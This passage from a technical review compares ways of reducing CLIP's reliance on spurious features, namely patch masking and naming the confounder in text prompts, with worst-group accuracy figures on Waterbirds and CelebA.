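However, the answer depends largely on how the researchers defined the object. On datasets where they expected a background shortcut, they defined it as the cluster least similar to the text, which makes the difference positive almost automatically. On datasets such as CelebA, they reversed the rule. The prediction therefore mostly reflects their expectation, and the same problem weakens the study's finding that background patches outrank the bird on Waterbirds. Following the prediction also did slightly worse on average than only dropping patches, without masking (49.4% against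 51.1%).

Masking also increased the processing time per image from 15.7 milliseconds for an ordinary pass to 55.2. Segmenting images in batches of 128 on the GPU reduced this to about 27.5 milliseconds.

### Naming the confounder in the prompt

A simpler idea is to mention the spurious feature, or confounder, in the text prompt. *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) tests this with CLIP's ViT-L/14. In its version of CelebA, the task is to predict gender and the confounder is hair colour.

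| What the text asks for | Worst group, Waterbirds | Worst group, CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| the class | 59.4 | 77.7 |
| the class, ignoring the confounder | 61.4 | 86.7 |
| the class and the confounder together | 57.4 | 78.5 |
| the confounder alone | 90.6 | 95.0 |

Setlur and colleagues conclude that naming the confounder doesn't help much. Three of the four comparisons support this, but asking the model to ignore hair colour raised accuracy on CelebA by 9 points. They don't explain this exception.

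Lu and colleagues' results vary even more. They gave CLIP a text for every combination of class and background and predicted the class named in the text that best matched the image. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 35.4% to 49.8% for ResNet-50 but lowered it from 31.9% to 10.4% for ViT-L/14.

Naming the background in the class texts may not help. Suppose the embedding of "a waterbird on land" is the sum of a waterbird vector and a land vector. An image of a waterbird in a forest matches the land background best, so the classifier chooses between "a waterbird on land" and "a landbird on land". The land vector adds the same amount to both scores and cancels, as a shared context does in prompt tuning. If the landbird vector is already biased toward forests, that bias remains. Real text embeddings don't add up exactly, so these texts could still help or hurt.

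The last row of the table shows that CLIP is much better at recognising the confounder than at ignoring it. Setlur and colleagues use CLIP's ability to recognise the confounder to sort labelled training images into groups, as Debiased Prompt Tuning does. Across five image and language tasks, the resulting classifier's worst-group accuracy came close to that of GroupDRO with human group labels.
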